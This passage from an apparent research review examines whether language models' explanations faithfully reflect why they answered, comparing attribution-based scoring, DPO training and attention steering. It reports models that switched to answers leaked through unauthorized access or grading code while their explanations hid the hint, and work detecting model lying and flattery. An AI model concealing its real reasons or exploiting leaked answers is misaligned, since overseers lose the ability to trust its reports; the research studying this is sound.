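Li and colleagues had found the opposite with the same two models. In their tests, Qwen predicted the effect of removing a hint far better than Llama did. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that the advantage may be fragile, and that with such varied data, both models may still be learning how the target usually behaves, so any inside knowledge would show up only after that.

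The scoring could also explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues required the model to predict the new answer, as well as whether the answer would change. Qwen can do this by working out the question without the hint, because the answer it reaches will tend to be the one it has to predict. Llama has to guess how a different model would solve the question. Qwen therefore has an advantage that doesn't require knowing why it gave its original answer. Scoring only the yes/no part of both models' predictions would make the two studies easier to compare.

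Zeng and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a model's own predictions, but Mayne and colleagues found a small advantage for a model's own explanations over borrowed ones. This advantage also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which write no reasoning before they answer, so access to their own reasoning text can't fully account for it.

The largest reported advantage comes from *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), which trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer questions about its own conduct in a separate role called the observer. The observer detected behaviour such as lying and flattery with an average score of 0.907, where 0.5 is chance. Two larger models trained on the same data scored 0.684 and 0.647. However, another model that only read the transcripts, without this training, scored 0.828, so the two trained models' low scores may reflect the models themselves,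 or how they responded to the training, more than the limits of what an outsider can know. The comparison also did not include the reverse test, training Qwen on data about the other two models, which would show whether they too have an advantage in describing themselves.

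## Using attribution scores to improve whole explanations

The reward that Cheah and colleagues used checks an explanation for only one planted word or phrase. Attribution scores, which estimate how much each word of the input contributed to a piece of output, can be used to judge the whole explanation. One can compute them for both the model's answer and its explanation. If "hate" contributed most to the answer but "early" contributed most to the explanation, the two depended on different parts of the tweet.

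### Comparing two rankings

Parcalabescu and Frank made this comparison with a measure called CC-SHAP, which uses Shapley values averaged over the words of the explanation. CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example, so they tested only 100 examples per task. Admoni, Amir and colleagues made the comparison fast enough for training in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*.

They start from the log probability of the whole output:

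$$\text{SLP}(x, y) = \sum_{t} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt and y_t is the output's t-th token (a word or piece of a word). The paper uses two attribution methods. LIME blanks out random sets of prompt tokens 500 times, then fits a weight for each token so that the weights best predict how the total changes. Layer Integrated Gradients (LIG) moves from a blank prompt to the real one in 25 steps and adds up how sensitive the total is to each token along the way.

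The table shows the comparison for "I hate waking up early". All the scores are invented, and those for the answer are the influence scores used earlier. Explanation A is "Early mornings are unpleasant for the writer", and explanation B is "The writer uses the word 'hate'". Ranks are in brackets.

| Word | Answer "Negative" | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.01 (4) | 0.6 (4) | 0.4 (3) |
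| hate | 0.54 (1) | 1.5 (2) | 3.0 (1) |
| waking | 0.02 (3) | 1.2 (3) | 0.2 (4) |
| up | −0.01 (5) | 0.3 (5) | 0.5 (2) |
| early | 0.11 (2) | 2.4 (1) | 0.1 (5) |

Spearman rank correlation uses only the ranks. If d is the difference between a word's two ranks and m is the number of words,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

For explanation A, only "hate" and "early" swap places, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.90. For explanation B, the squared differences add up to 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120/120, or 0.

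Cosine similarity uses the scores themselves. It multiplies the two scores for each word, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two lists of scores, treated as vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum b_i^2}}$$

This gives 0.63 for explanation A and 0.96 for explanation B, which reverses their order. Cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest scores, so B does well by relying on "hate". Spearman correlation gives the order of "I", "waking" and "up" as much weight as the order of the words that mattered, even though those three words contribute almost equally to the answer.

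### Which measure separates good explanations from bad

Admoni and colleagues collected over 85,000 answers from two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They had the models explain each answer five times, for a total of 428,000 explanations, and computed attribution scores for the answers and explanations. How closely an explanation's scores matched its answer's scores was almost unrelated to whether the answer was correct.

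They preferred Spearman correlation to cosine similarity because it spread the five explanations' scores further apart, and training on better and worse explanations requires a clear difference between them. For the larger model on the common-sense questions of ECQA, with LIME, the worst of the five explanations averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32 by Spearman correlation, compared with 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity.

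But noise also creates spread. If these prompts have about 60 tokens, which is a rough guess, five random rankings would produce a gap of about 0.3 between the best and worst correlation with the answer's ranking. The observed gap was 0.27.

The two attribution methods also often rank different explanations first. On 10,880 ECQA questions, LIME and LIG gave the same explanation the top score about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Random rankings of five explanations would agree this often, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement moderate. At least one of the methods must therefore be poor at identifying the best explanation, unless they measure entirely different things.

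### Training on pairs of explanations

For each question, Admoni and colleagues paired the explanation that had the highest Spearman correlation with the one that had the lowest. They trained on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced for learning from people's preferences without reinforcement learning. DPO makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one by minimising

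$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

where y⁺ is the preferred explanation, y⁻ the rejected one, π_θ the model in training and π₀ a fixed copy of the original. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The bracket measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred explanation. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the comparison with the original model builds in a limit on how far the new model departs from it.

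The setting β controls how tight this limit is, and Admoni and colleagues used high values, between 5 and 9. With β at 5.13, σ reaches 0.99 once training has multiplied the ratio of the preferred explanation's probability to the rejected one's by about 2.5. With β at 0.1, a common value, the ratio would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁰. Large changes to the models would therefore have improved the training objective little more than small ones.

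The table gives the average Spearman correlation before and after training. In the middle column, the untrained model answers and the trained model explains.

| Model, questions and attribution method | Both untrained | Only explainer trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ECQA, LIME | 0.182 | 0.202 | 0.206 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy, LIME | 0.120 | 0.150 | 0.149 |
| 3B, ECQA, LIME | 0.225 | 0.227 | 0.247 |
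| 3B, ARC-Easy, LIME | 0.207 | 0.215 | 0.232 |
| 8B, ECQA, LIG | 0.425 | 0.427 | 0.437 |
| 8B, ARC-Easy, LIG | 0.456 | 0.468 | 0.471 |
| 3B, ECQA, LIG | 0.367 | 0.372 | 0.419 |
| 3B, ARC-Easy, LIG | 0.432 | 0.440 | 0.462 |

The gains are consistent but small, between 0.01 and 0.05. Admoni and colleagues report them as percentages, which can make them look much larger. For example, they report a 92.6% improvement for the worst explanations on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where the score rose from −0.019 to 0.018. Accuracy barely changed.

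For the smaller model, at least two thirds of the gain disappears when the untrained model gives the answers. Most of its improvement therefore depends on changes in how it answers, a problem that also affects the results of Doi and colleagues. An explanation's scores can also change even if its wording doesn't, because they depend on the probabilities the model assigns to the text. Scoring the same explanations with the model before and after training would show how much of the gain comes from better explanations.

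With LIME, the gains carried over to the two sets of questions not used in training, where the average rose by 0.015 to 0.026 when the trained model both answered and explained. The gains did not carry over between attribution methods. When Admoni and colleagues trained the models with LIG and tested them with LIME, the average rose or fell by less than 0.005. When they repeated the experiment with a Qwen 2.5 model, the worst score rose only from 0.1083 to 0.1087 and the median fell from 0.242 to 0.232, although they say that the trends hold.

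They argue that the models did not exploit quirks of one attribution method, because cosine similarity, which was not used in training, also improved. This is weak evidence, since both measures use the same attribution scores and a quirk in those scores could raise both. Training another copy on pairs in random order would show how much of the gain comes from the attribution scores.

Attribution can also correct a flaw in more ordinary preference training, in which a reward model scores explanations. A reward model given only the text can favour an explanation that hides what the language model did. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) also gave the reward model an attribution of the answer. This reduced misleading explanations in two tests where the prompt contained information the language model was told not to use.

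### Why supervised fine-tuning failed

Admoni and colleagues also fine-tuned the larger model on the preferred explanations alone. On ECQA with LIME, this lowered the model's average Spearman correlation from 0.182 to 0.107, whereas DPO raised it to 0.206. Supervised fine-tuning had worked for Doi and colleagues, who trained on one-word targets built from attribution scores, but the two experiments differ in many ways.

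| | Doi and colleagues | Admoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | A word found by measurement, or an edit built from it | The best-scoring of the model's own five explanations |
| Model | Tulu-2, 7B and 13B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Task | Classifying tweets, sentence pairs and headlines | Common-sense questions with five options |
| Training | One pass, with instruction data mixed in | Ten passes |
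| Score | Whether following the explanation flips the answer | Agreement between two rankings |

Nobody has tested any of these differences separately. Admoni and colleagues varied only the training method, using one model, one dataset and one attribution method. They conclude that the comparison with rejected explanations is essential, but their supervised fine-tuning also lacked DPO's limit on departing from the original model and used a higher learning rate. Testing supervised fine-tuning with the same limit would separate the effect of the limit from the effect of the comparison.

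The training target may matter most. Doi and colleagues' constructed attributions passed their check far more often than the models' own, so they contained something the models didn't already express. Admoni and colleagues' targets were texts the model had already written, and some of them may have scored highest by luck. A one-word target, such as a yes/no answer, also applies the whole correction to the word that matters.

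A poor target would explain a lack of improvement, but not such a large drop. The score itself might explain the drop. After ten passes, the model may be so practised at this kind of explanation that each sentence depends less on the question's exact wording. The contributions would then be smaller and their ranking noisier, even if the explanations read the same. Fine-tuning another copy on the worst-scoring explanations could test this. If its score fell just as far, the choice of explanations would not be the cause.

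### Steering attention without training

Attribution scores can also guide an explanation while the model writes it. Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026), in *Faithfulness Serum*, do this without changing the model's weights:

1. The model answers a question.
2. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the answer and gives each token of the question a relevance between 0 and 1.
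3. While the model writes its explanation, the software adds extra attention to the relevant tokens in three layers (17 to 19), where the model appears to commit to an answer.

If A is the attention that the model pays to a token, R the token's relevance and α the strength of the intervention, the new attention is

$$A' = A + \alpha R$$

When α is 0.06, the setting for Llama 3.1 8B, the attention on a token with a relevance of 0.9 rises from 0.02 to 0.074. Alon and colleagues chose the highest α that didn't make the text repetitive.

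Their test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question and keeps 1,000 cases of each kind in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The explanation passes if another language model judges that it used the hint. Three people agreed with this judge about 93% of the time. The table shows pass rates without and with the intervention. In the middle column, the prompt asks specifically for any hint from outside the question.

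| Hint | Llama, general prompt | Llama, asked about hints | Qwen 2.5 7B, general prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 36.1% → 47.7% | 59.4% → 65.6% | 66.3% → 69.1% |
| An answer from unauthorized access | 8.6% → 15.9% | 48.3% → 62.3% | 14.1% → 29.6% |
| An answer in the question's metadata | 3.0% → 10.0% | 7.2% → 13.4% | 11.6% → 22.3% |
| Grading code that reveals the answer | 2.8% → 10.7% | 24.5% → 25.8% | 14.4% → 17.3% |

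The intervention helped in every case shown, but most explanations still left out the hint, except when the hint was a professor's opinion. For Llama, asking about hints helped more than the intervention did for three of the four kinds of hint. But asking, unlike the intervention, requires someone to suspect a hint.

The relevance scores seem to matter. Alon and colleagues replaced them with scores based only on the model's attention and tested 100 examples per hint. For the professor's opinion, the pass rate was 45% with the attention-based scores, 49% with the original method and 34% with no intervention. For the grading code, the pass rates were 4%, 10% and 3%, respectively.

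Every hint in the test had changed the answer, so the results show only the true positive rate. Running the method on hints that left the answer unchanged would show whether it also makes the model claim that those hints affected its answer.

*NeuroFaith* (2025), also without training, steers the model's internal activity in a direction associated with faithful explanations. On two-step reasoning questions, this made 8% to 11% of unfaithful explanations faithful by the paper's own measure.

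### Length and the right reason

Neither Admoni and colleagues nor Alon and colleagues control for explanation length. Admoni and colleagues ask for brief explanations and limit them to 400 tokens, but they don't match the lengths of the two explanations in a pair or report whether training changed explanation length. Length could affect their score, because a longer explanation can repeat more of the question, and repeated words are likely to get high attribution scores. If the preferred explanations were usually longer, DPO would also teach the model to write longer explanations.

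Alon and colleagues count mentions, and longer explanations have room for more of them. An adaptive version of their method adjusts the intervention strength for each explanation until 35% to 45% of its words are distinct. This version raised the pass rate for the grading code from 10.7% to 34.0%. But text repeats more words as it gets longer, so the procedure tends to intervene more strongly on short explanations than on long ones.

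Even at equal length, matching rankings don't show that an explanation gives the right reason. "The tweet is negative because the writer hates early mornings" and "The tweet is negative because the writer only pretends to hate early mornings" probably depend on the same words. An explanation can also name the true cause and get the rest wrong. In one of Alon and colleagues' examples, the question is which membrane's fluid protects an embryo, and unauthorized access reveals the right answer, the amnion. The steered explanation cites the access as an influence on the choice but attributes the protective function to the chorion, another option.

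In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava tested measures of faithfulness on explanations whose truth they controlled. They made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For example, both versions answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but one has Berlin stored as the capital and the other has London. For the first version, a good measure should score the Berlin explanation higher than the London explanation. All seven measures they tested, including CC-SHAP, often did no better than chance. Running the same test on the LIME and LIG scores would show whether they are good enough to use for choosing training examples.
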